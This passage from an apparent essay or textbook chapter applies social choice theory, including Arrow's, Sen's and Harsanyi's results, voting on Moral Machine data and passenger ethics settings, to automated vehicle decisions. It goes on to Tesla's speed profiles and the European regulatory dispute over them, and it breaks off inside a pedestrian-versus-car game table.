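Another method is the Borda count, which awards points for rank. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, all three options tie at 3 points. Adding an option that nobody ranks first can break this tie. Suppose the planner generates a fourth trajectory, Closer, which passes slightly nearer to the cyclist than Close and saves no time. All three stakeholders rank it just below Close. With points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Close now wins with 6, while Follow gets 5, Wide 4 and Closer 3. If the extra trajectory were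 a slightly clumsier version of Wide, Wide would win instead. Planners that sample trajectories at random produce many such near-copies.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these troubles aren't peculiar to majority voting and the Borda count. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of at least three options and return a ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

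- Any rankings allowed: the rule gives an answer whatever combination of rankings people hold.
- Consistency: the group's ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- Independence: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose preferences the group adopts whatever the others think.

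No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails consistency, and the Borda count fails independence, because including Closer changed the order of Close and Wide.

The proof shows how the power to decide shrinks to one person. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions. A set of people is decisive if the group always adopts any preference they share. Everyone together is decisive, by unanimity. Suppose the cyclist and the passenger are also decisive as a pair. In the example they both prefer Wide to Follow, so the group does too. If the group also ranks Close above Follow, it sides with the passenger against the other two. Otherwise, it ranks Follow at least as high as Close. Since it ranks Wide above Follow, it must then rank Wide above Close, which only the cyclist wants. Either way, one person prevails against everyone else on some pair of options.

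Independence extends this power to every pair of options. Suppose the passenger is the one who always gets Close over Follow. Suppose also that the passenger ranks Close first, Follow second and Wide third, while the other two both put Follow first. The group puts Close above Follow because the passenger does, and Follow above Wide because everyone does. It must therefore put Close above Wide, however the other two rank that pair. By independence, nobody's opinion of Follow can affect this result, so the passenger always gets Close over Wide. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes the passenger a dictator. By the same argument, a larger decisive group can be divided until one decisive person is left.

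### When the voters are criteria

The proof still holds if the voters are criteria for ranking the trajectories instead of people. In the example, ranking by risk gives the order Follow, Wide, Close, and ranking by delay gives the reverse. Ranking by lane-keeping puts Follow and Close equal first and Wide last. Follow and Close each beat Wide on two of the three criteria and tie with each other. This produces no cycle, but Wide comes last even though two of the three stakeholders prefer it to Follow.

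Arrow's theorem applies to criteria when the planner uses only the order of the trajectories on each criterion and must handle any combination of orders. A dictator is then a criterion that always overrides the others, as the top rule does in a lexicographic ordering. Strict priority is therefore one of the options the theorem leaves open. It is much easier to defend for criteria than for people because a criterion has no interests of its own, although a passenger who cares mostly about delay can still object if that criterion is always overridden.

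Planners usually have more than a ranking of the options on each criterion, because they estimate delay in seconds and risk as a probability. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility result still holds when every voter reports a numerical utility, as long as the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary and the scales can't be compared with each other. Comparing criteria requires an exchange rate, such as the price that a transport department puts on a minute or on a small risk of death. With such a rate, the theorem allows a cost function that adds up risk and delay, but engineers who refuse to compare the two have to give up another of the theorem's conditions.

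### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen also found a conflict between unanimity and personal freedom that arises without assuming independence. Suppose Nora and Tom commute to the same office in separate automated cars. The operator has one licence for a brisk mode, which takes corners harder but stays within the law and affects only the passenger's comfort. The licence can go to Nora, to Tom or to neither.

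Nora dislikes the mode and would prefer that neither of them had it, but she would rather have it herself than let Tom start to like driving fast. Tom would enjoy having it, but he would rather Nora had it, because she is always late.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Neither | Nora has it | Tom has it |
| Tom | Nora has it | Tom has it | Neither |

If each person has the final say over the ride in their own car, Nora chooses "Neither" over "Nora has it", and Tom chooses "Tom has it" over "Neither". But both would rather Nora had it than Tom. These three preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule that accepts all possible preferences can respect unanimity and also give two people the final say over one pair of options each.

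One reply, in the spirit of Dworkin's distinction, is to discount unanimous preferences when they rest on opinions about other people's business. The philosopher Robert Nozick instead treated rights as limits on the available options, set before any ranking. In a planner, that would mean a hard constraint that nobody gets the brisk mode without agreeing to it. Nora refuses, so Tom gets the mode, even though both would rather Nora had it. They could still agree privately that she will take it.

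Sen's paradox matters for interior cameras, routes and ride smoothness, where a choice can be one person's to make. It matters less for overtaking a cyclist, because the gap between the vehicle and the cyclist isn't for either the cyclist or the passenger to decide alone.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems to point the other way. He assumed that each individual's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's preferences meet them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

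$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

If society also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, every weight can be positive.

If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's utility can therefore depend only on the individual utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and the same must be true of society's utility. Only a linear function of the individual utilities meets this requirement for gambles with any odds.

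Choices between gambles show how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which rankings do not. Suppose the passenger is indifferent between Wide for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of Close and a 20% chance of Follow. On a scale where Close is 1 and Follow is 0, Wide is then worth 0.8. With similar invented figures for the others, the tie disappears.

| | Wide | Follow | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
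| Cyclist | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Road authority | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Sum with the authority's weight tripled | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Sum with the passenger's weight multiplied by five | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

Here Harsanyi's weighted sum selects Wide, which no fixed linear weights on risk and delay could do. It can because it adds people's utilities, and each person's utility can depend on risk and delay in any way. His theorem is a good argument for adding utilities across people, but it doesn't support a planner that multiplies raw scores by constants.

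Harsanyi's assumptions don't favour any one set of weights, yet the last two rows of the table show that the weights can change what the car does. Tripling the authority's weight makes the car follow, while multiplying the passenger's by five makes it squeeze past. Even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units, because multiplying all of the passenger's utilities by ten and dividing the passenger's weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

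A common way to fix the units is to score each person's best available option 1 and the worst 0, as the table does, but this lets irrelevant options affect the result again. Suppose the planner adds a trajectory that brushes the cyclist's handlebar, which is worth −9 on her old scale. After rescaling, Wide is still worth 1 to her, but Follow is now worth 0.93 and Close 0.9. If the others like the new option slightly less than Close, their scores for the original three don't change. The totals become 2.0 for Close, 1.93 for Follow and 1.8 for Wide, so the car now passes close because a much worse option was added. Richer information therefore avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, unless somebody compares the scales by a standard that doesn't depend on the available options.

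Critics also dispute Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose a car must expose one of two equally careful cyclists to a small risk, and their utilities are the same. His sum of utilities is the same whether the software always picks the cyclist on the left or tosses a coin. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society should prefer the toss in such cases because it is fairer.

For traffic, the assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities may be the weaker one. A cyclist and the car behind her will have different estimates of what is about to happen. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that when individuals differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a society that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity generally has to copy one individual's preferences. Engineers can avoid this by using one agreed estimate of risk for everybody, but then the car may override a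 preference that everyone on the road shares if it rests on beliefs that conflict with that estimate.

### A voting system with 1.3 million voters

The largest attempt to apply social choice theory to automated vehicles used data from the Moral Machine. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a system for crashes in which every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do. Their data contained 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people.

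First they fitted a model to each voter. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they are passengers, and gives the voter a weight for each. The probability that voter $i$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P_i(x\succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the voter's list of weights and $\Phi$ converts the difference in utility into a probability along a bell curve. A car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged all the lists in advance. The car would simply choose the outcome with the highest utility according to the average.

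They proved that it doesn't matter which common voting rule one then applies to the averaged model. The Borda count, counting first places and counting head-to-head wins all accept the outcome with the highest utility. With the Borda count or head-to-head wins, removing losing options doesn't change the winner.

In a sense this escapes Arrow's theorem, but the proof concerns the averaged model, which describes a society whose members share one set of utilities and differ only by random noise. Such a society has no majority cycles. If the cyclist, passenger and road authority each assigned utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, every option would average 1. The model would represent them as people who pick at random, and averaging would have removed the conflict between them before any voting rule was applied.

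Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 simulated dilemmas. The averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, the Borda winner is the option with more of the modelled votes, so the averaged model almost never chose the option the minority preferred.

The test doesn't establish that the individual models were right. Each estimated 23 weights from only about 14 choices. In a separate test with simulated voters who had only ten weights each, the learned models found the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, which is plausible for random errors but not for ones that most visitors share.

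Designers also have to make several decisions themselves, however many people vote. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate view, because the result depends on whose views count (which he calls standing), how they are measured and how they are combined. Designers have to settle these questions at the start, since any process for settling them would need its own voters and voting rule. In his example of a car that learns its driving style from its occupants, the occupants benefit from speed, while nearly everyone else benefits from lower energy use. One study found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. The three-way tie over the overtake also depends on standing, since one more cyclist would make Wide win the Borda count and one more passenger would make Close win.

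### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the averaging step more closely. Its model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Only the ratios between weights affect a choice, so each group's weights can be represented as a direction. The angle between the two directions measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on about half of randomly drawn pairs of options.

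Let $\theta_A$ be the majority's direction, $\theta_D$ the minority's, and $\alpha$ the minority's share of the population. The average points along $\theta_C$, and the minority wins this fraction of the disputes:

$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C,\theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D,\theta_A)},\qquad \theta_C\propto\alpha\,\theta_D+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A$$

Some values of this formula show how quickly the minority loses influence.

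| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won if the groups disagree on 1 choice in 6 | On half of choices | On 5 choices in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

With averaging, the minority wins almost its proportional share of disputes when the groups nearly agree, but a 30% minority wins only one in eight when they disagree about most things, which is when it most needs a compromise.

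These figures depend on honest answers, and both groups have a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier survey example, cyclists want the car to wait 30 seconds and passengers want 5. With equal numbers of each, the cyclists can raise the average to 30 by answering 55. The passengers would then answer with a number below 5.

Feffer and colleagues prove that in the two-group model, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group gains by changing its answers. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that cancel the minority's influence and make the average match the majority's true preferences. Sometimes no stable outcome exists, because the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. For a 30% minority, this happens once the groups disagree on about 86% of choices.

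Few visitors to the Moral Machine probably distorted their answers to influence future cars. The result would matter more if regulators announced that a survey would set the weights. Individuals would gain little by lying, but a taxi company or a cycling organisation could tell thousands of people what to answer. Real groups are also less uniform than those in the model, which could weaken the result, although Feffer and colleagues think the problem would persist.

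Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. The first is to take the median of each weight, which removes the incentive for individuals to lie. In the survey example, if most respondents were passengers, the median would be 5 seconds however high a number the cyclists gave. But for the same reason, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time. They mention the usual complaint that this leaves too much to chance. If the software drew a new person for every trip, it would also make cars harder to predict, since a cyclist wouldn't know whether the next car would hang back or squeeze past.

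### Restricting the preferences

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, though some may never occur. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't arise if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote.

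The three trajectories do lie along a line, running from Follow to Close to Wide according to how far the car moves out. The passenger and the road authority have preferences of Black's type, but the cyclist doesn't, because she ranks the middle option last. Her preference is reasonable, since the dangerous choice is to overtake without moving out far enough. If she disliked being followed more than being passed closely, there would be no cycle, and Close would win. Black's condition may fit better when the car is already going to overtake and only the size of the gap is left to choose.

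Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, restrict preferences in another way. They use statistical models like the one behind the voting system, in which each option's utility varies randomly around a typical value. If the majority preferences that such a model generates contain no cycles, many well-known voting rules pick the same best option. Without that restriction, seven standard rules can select an option while rejecting another that at least as many people prefer to it. Fioravanti and colleagues think agreement between rules would help designers justify a car's decisions, because designers could cite the good properties of all the rules at once. But these justifications depend on how well the model fits people's preferences, so designers would need to check people's actual answers for cycles before relying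 on it. The majority preferences of the road users in the example do contain a cycle.

### Several agreements instead of one

Another approach is to drop the requirement for a single ranking that covers everybody. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues represent each person by a table of how well each option serves each value, a set of weights on the values, and a limit on how far the person will move from either. Software links people with similar views, then repeatedly moves each person's table and weights towards the average of the people they are linked to and back towards their own position. It cuts a link when keeping it would push somebody past their limit, so the population ends up in groups, each with its own agreement.

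In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing based on power, tradition and safety. Based on the published scores, one friend rates the private car 7 and sharing 1, while the other three prefer sharing, one of them only by 4.4 to 3.6. A single agreement could leave the first friend with almost nothing, but several agreements would allow that friend to travel alone.

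Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher individual utilities than existing methods achieved on two sets of survey data. We should expect some improvement because they measure utility by how close an agreement is to a person's own views, and smaller groups can reach closer agreements, with a perfect match in a group of one. The approach suits decisions that different groups can make separately, such as how towns set default speeds on their own streets. It can't settle how much room a car should leave when overtaking a cyclist, because the car can leave only one gap, even if the cyclist and the passenger belong to different groups.

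### Planning with several moral theories

The voters can also be moral theories. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about which theory is right, and the same mathematics can represent a society whose members follow different theories. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, designed a planner to handle moral uncertainty. The people who must approve the system choose and rank the theories, with ties allowed. Each theory keeps its own kind of information, so a plan can be assessed by its expected harm under a utilitarian theory and by whether it breaks a rule under a duty-based one.

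The test case is a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take some from a neighbour's house. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes the neighbour's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only the neighbour dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting. A duty not to steal, however, favours waiting.

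To choose between plans, the software evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight. An outcome counts against a plan if it violates a theory, another plan could have avoided the violation, and the first plan was foreseeably more likely to cause it. The software chooses the plan with the lowest total probability of such outcomes. This fits a common intuition that a decision can be right even if it turns out badly, as long as the risk was acceptable at the time.

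Minimizing the probability of regret takes into account how likely a plan is to break a duty, but not how serious the breach would be. Suppose a car has two equally ranked duties, not to hit anyone and not to arrive late. Overtaking carries a 1% chance of a collision, and following makes the passenger late for certain. The probability of regret is 1% for overtaking and 100% for following, so the car overtakes, even though a collision is far worse than being late. Ranking the collision duty higher would prevent this, but the top-ranked theory would then decide whenever it prefers one plan to another, which violates the condition against dictators. When theories are tied, the planner violates independence, because a plan is regrettable only if a better alternative was available.

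### Weights that depend on the situation

A more common approach gives every theory a credence, which is a degree of confidence or a share of public support, and chooses the action with the highest credence-weighted score. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that these credences should change with the situation. A theory that judges actions by their consequences should get less weight when the machine can't predict those consequences well. The paper adjusts the credences separately for each action, because a machine may be able to predict the consequences of one action but not another.

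Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small firefighting robot that can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and duty-based ethics with 0.4. The robot can't reliably predict how many people the insulin would save, so they cut utilitarianism's credence to 0.13 or 0.2, depending on the formula, when scoring the insulin. With a credence of 0.2, the insulin scores 0.2 and the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences give scores of 0.6 and 1.2, so the robot would have saved the patient without the cut.

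The method does not satisfy unanimity, the condition that seems hardest to dispute. Szabo and Modgil show this with two versions of utilitarianism that both rank the insulin higher.

| | Credence for the insulin | Score of the insulin | Credence for the patient | Score of the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
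| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, contrary to both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. At Berkeley, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. They conclude that violating unanimity may be acceptable here, and that the violation shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

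The reversal may simply be an artifact of where two-level utilitarianism's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both of the theory's scores, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. The theory still prefers the insulin by the same margin, but the weighted totals are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot follows the unanimous advice. If each theory's credence were the same for every action, shifting its scale would move all the totals equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Letting credences differ between actions therefore requires the theories to share a zero point, which even Harsanyi's sum does not need. For a car approaching a blind bend, it seems simpler to leave the weights alone and represent the poor view as a wider range of possible outcomes.

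## Who should set the vehicle's priorities, and how will others react?

One way to avoid combining everybody's preferences is to let each passenger choose an ethics setting, which determines whose interests the vehicle favours and by how much. Philosophers have mostly discussed these settings for unavoidable crashes, but Tesla already sells cars with settings for everyday driving, such as Chill and Hurry. Either kind of setting affects people who didn't choose it, and some of them will change their behaviour in response.

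### A knob for the passenger

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a knob with three positions for unavoidable crashes. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in the egoistic position it does the opposite. In the impartial position, it minimises the number of deaths and settles ties by a default or at random. A parent could turn the knob towards egoism whenever a child is in the car.

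Since a real car would know only probabilities, they also describe a continuous knob. Its position $x$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and $1-x$ is the weight on the life of someone outside. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p$, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability $q$. The car swerves when

$$x\,p<(1-x)\,q.$$

At 0.6, passengers value their own lives one and a half times as much as a stranger's. If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.9, the car swerves because the passenger's weighted risk, 0.30, is lower than the pedestrian's, 0.36. If $q$ is only 0.7, the pedestrian's weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. At 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they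 would let each legal system decide how much selfishness to allow.

Their main argument for the knob is also legal. A driver who saves her own life at someone else's expense can often plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm in order to escape a present danger. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is in no danger, so the defence may not apply. Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would accept a car that its programmers had designed to kill several people to save one passenger. If the passenger makes the choice, the defence may apply again, because the passenger's own life is at stake.

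That seems optimistic, because the paper itself says the danger has to be present, and a passenger who sets the knob at home is in no more danger than the programmer was. The paper also accepts that the passenger might owe compensation, that insurers would probably charge more for an egoistic setting, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed illegal choices would be liable too.

The moral argument for the knob is that people disagree about these choices and neither a carmaker nor a government has obvious authority to make them for everyone. But the knob gives passengers a choice that pedestrians don't have. In the cyclist example, a passenger who could set the weight on risk in the weighted sum would choose a weight below one half, and the car would make the close pass that the cyclist fears most. A more considerate passenger could choose a weight that gives Follow, but no weight would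 give Wide.

Engineers could limit the passenger's choices. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) describes a simulated car with five settings, based on utilitarianism, distributive justice, Kantian ethics, altruism and ethical egoism. Each setting ranks eight concerns about harm to people inside and outside the car, and legal requirements apply to all five settings. In the simplest scenario, every setting made the car turn left. In another, the utilitarian car stayed on course and hit one person, while the altruistic car turned left to protect the pedestrians, at greater risk to its passengers. A passenger's choice may therefore make no difference in many crashes. Where it does, people outside the car have to rely mainly on the legal limits for protection.

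### What people want from their own car and from other people's

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence of what people would choose. It reports six online surveys from 2015 with a total of 1,928 US residents, each paid 25 cents. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

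Participants were reluctant to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a co-worker or a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale of 1 to 100. With a family member aboard, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths, and 50 for one that would protect them even if ten or twenty pedestrians died. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 for their own.

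Participants did not want the government to resolve the conflict either. Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

These figures are a poor forecast of sales. Hardly anyone had ridden in an automated car in 2015, the participants were not a representative sample, and every death in the scenarios was certain. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion at the start of a new public issue may not last. In the later German survey by Krügel and Uhl, people accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the conflict is milder when people face a small risk instead of certain death. But the survey didn't cover what people would buy, so it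 doesn't contradict the finding that they want more protection from their own car than they think is right.

### The case for one setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a personal ethics setting would leave everybody worse off, including the people who chose it. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the rule they want governments to impose instead: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

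*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises an example in which three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and nobody knows in advance who will sit where. Only the people in one car can survive. If the cars follow a common rule of saving the larger number, one person dies, so each person's chance of dying is one in three. If instead one car decides and protects its own passengers, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides, the expected number of deaths is 1.5 and each person's chance of dying is one in two.

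The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by making the selfish choice whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone makes it than when nobody does. Suppose that in each dilemma a car must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. Johanna then faces an average of five dilemmas as a pedestrian for every one she faces as a passenger. The table gives her risk of death, with her chance of being the passenger in a dilemma as one unit.

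| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Johanna's car protects her | 0 | 5 |

A protective car lowers Johanna's risk by one unit in both columns, so she has a selfish reason to choose it. If everyone does the same, each person's risk is 5, while a mandatory rule would have kept it at 1. No one can achieve this improvement alone, because a person's own setting doesn't affect the cars that endanger them when they walk.

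The argument fails if people care enough about strangers. If the choice is between their own life and five strangers' lives, anyone who values a stranger's life at more than a fifth of their own will choose to minimise deaths without a law requiring it. On Contissa and colleagues' knob, that means any position below about 0.83. Gogoll and Müller predict that considerate people would eventually switch to a selfish setting because others take advantage of them. The table alone doesn't support this prediction, because switching saves Johanna one unit whether or not the others are selfish. She would need another motive, such as resentment.

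It also fails when the same number of people are at risk inside and outside the car. If the typical dilemma is between one passenger and one pedestrian, everyone's risk is the same whether all cars protect their passengers or all sacrifice them, so a mandate would not make anyone safer.

A third assumption is that people take turns as passengers and pedestrians. Suppose one of Johanna's neighbours rides as often as she does but walks only a tenth as much. His risk is 1 if every car minimises deaths and 0.5 if every car protects its passengers, so he is better off without the mandate. Someone who never travels by car has a risk of 0 with the mandate and 5 without it. The mandate may still be justified, but it is no longer in everyone's interest, so its supporters have to argue that pedestrians' claims should outweigh those of people who mostly travel by car.

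Bonnefon and colleagues raise the most practical objection: they think a mandate could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. In an invented example, human drivers kill five people per billion kilometres, automated cars kill one, and the mandate would prevent 1% of the deaths that automated cars cause. The mandate would then cause more deaths than it prevents if it reduced automated driving by more than about 0.25%. If dilemmas are as rare as Himmelreich and Davnall believe, it would prevent even fewer deaths. Gogoll and Müller could reply that governments should promote the cars in other ways, but with figures like these, even a small loss of buyers would be hard to make up for.

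Charging more for selfish settings could achieve some of what a mandate does. Contissa and colleagues give the example of a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. The car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% chance of the passenger's death. If insurers charged for the additional expected harm, most people would have a reason to choose a less selfish setting. But rich passengers could then buy the right to endanger others, so the law would also need to limit how selfish a setting could be.

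Bracanović rejects both types of setting. He argues that a passenger who chooses a selfish personal setting uses other people merely as a means to survive, while a mandatory setting lets the state use people merely as a means and takes the moral decision away from the passenger. He also objects to the mandatory setting on utilitarian grounds. Most people would refuse to let doctors kill one healthy patient to save five, partly because everyone would then be afraid of hospitals, and he thinks cars that may sacrifice people to save a larger number would cause similar fear. He would give cars no rule for choosing one human life over another.

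This is a coherent position for crash dilemmas, although a car that brakes in its lane also determines who gets hurt. It can't be applied to ordinary driving, because every car has to travel at some speed and leave some gap when it overtakes. The prisoner's dilemma seems more convincing there. A driver who chooses brisk lane changes arrives slightly sooner by making others brake, but if everyone chooses them, most of the time saved disappears and the added risk remains. However, "minimise harm" isn't a usable rule for ordinary driving, because it would slow every car to a walking pace.

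### The driving styles already on sale

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles. Sloth stays under the speed limit. Chill uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible. Standard follows the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still, with even more lane changes. Sloth is the default, but the car keeps the driver's last choice.

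The profile descriptions cover speed and lanes but don't mention cyclists, pedestrians or the drivers behind, so buyers can only guess how each profile divides risk. Buyers have also lost some control over speed. According to Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the steering-wheel scroll wheel that used to adjust the maximum speed now selects one of the five profiles. More assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, according to release notes quoted by The Autopian, which adds that Mad Max breaks speed limits in practice.

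Tesla was more open about breaking the law in an earlier set of profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs reproduced the descriptions, which said that in Average and Assertive the car "may perform rolling stops", meaning that it might not stop completely at a stop sign.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. Later that month, it contacted Tesla about the Mad Max setting. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the agency considers the driver fully responsible for controlling the car and obeying traffic law. That is correct about legal responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether a company may sell a setting that makes speeding easy.

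European regulators have had to answer that question because they approve a system before it goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's system a provisional national approval in April 2026, which other countries could choose to recognise. The approved version let drivers set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. At the end of September, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, called on the European Commission and member states to reject the speed function and one other in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

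Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* sets out the two complaints. The first is that UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, forbids letting the driver set a default offset that raises the system's maximum speed above the legal limit. The second is about a function that adjusts the maximum speed to the surroundings, including the speed of other cars. ETSC doesn't call this a direct breach, but it objects that speeding traffic is no guide to the legal limit. A car that matches the speed of surrounding traffic also influences other cars that do the same.

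Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on 3 November that RDW had approved a lower speed margin at Tesla's request. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. Tesla has also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* reports that Sweden had asked in June for settings above the limit to be removed, and that Germany wanted the name and maximum speed changed before it would support EU-wide approval.

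With the braking of 7 metres per second squared from the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 5 metres. After braking over the same distance, a car that began at 45 km/h, the old maximum in a 30 km/h zone, is still travelling at about 33 km/h. A car that began at 33 km/h, the new maximum, is travelling at about 14 km/h. The change therefore removes most, but not all, of the added danger to someone who steps out. It is less clear whether the change satisfies Regulation 171. A 10% offset still takes the car over the limit, although Tesla could argue that an offset that disappears at every start is not a default.

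As of 1 December 2026, the EU had not decided. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the member states' vote.

Limits on settings don't guarantee lawful driving. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that when a Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels, the car drove too fast in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where the law forbids it. According to Auto.cz, the testers had used neither of the functions that ETSC wants to ban, so the speeding came from how the system recognised or applied the limits. The car might have frightened those cyclists even if its passenger had chosen the gentlest setting.

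Personalisation within the law is easiest to defend when it affects only the people in the car, as with cabin temperature or gentler braking on an empty road. Even then, two passengers' preferences about each other's cars can produce Sen's paradox. A setting that changes how closely the car follows a bicycle is harder to defend, even if every option is legal, because traffic law sets a minimum that considerate drivers often exceed. Regulators could require manufacturers to publish how each profile changes speed, following distance and passing distance. Buyers would then know how the Hurry profile affects other people, and cyclists could object to it.

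### How other people change what a setting does

Engineers choose a setting for the traffic they know, but other road users may adapt to it. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed one such reaction in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treated an encounter at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but would rather give way than collide. The table below uses invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's first in each cell and the passenger's second.

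| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

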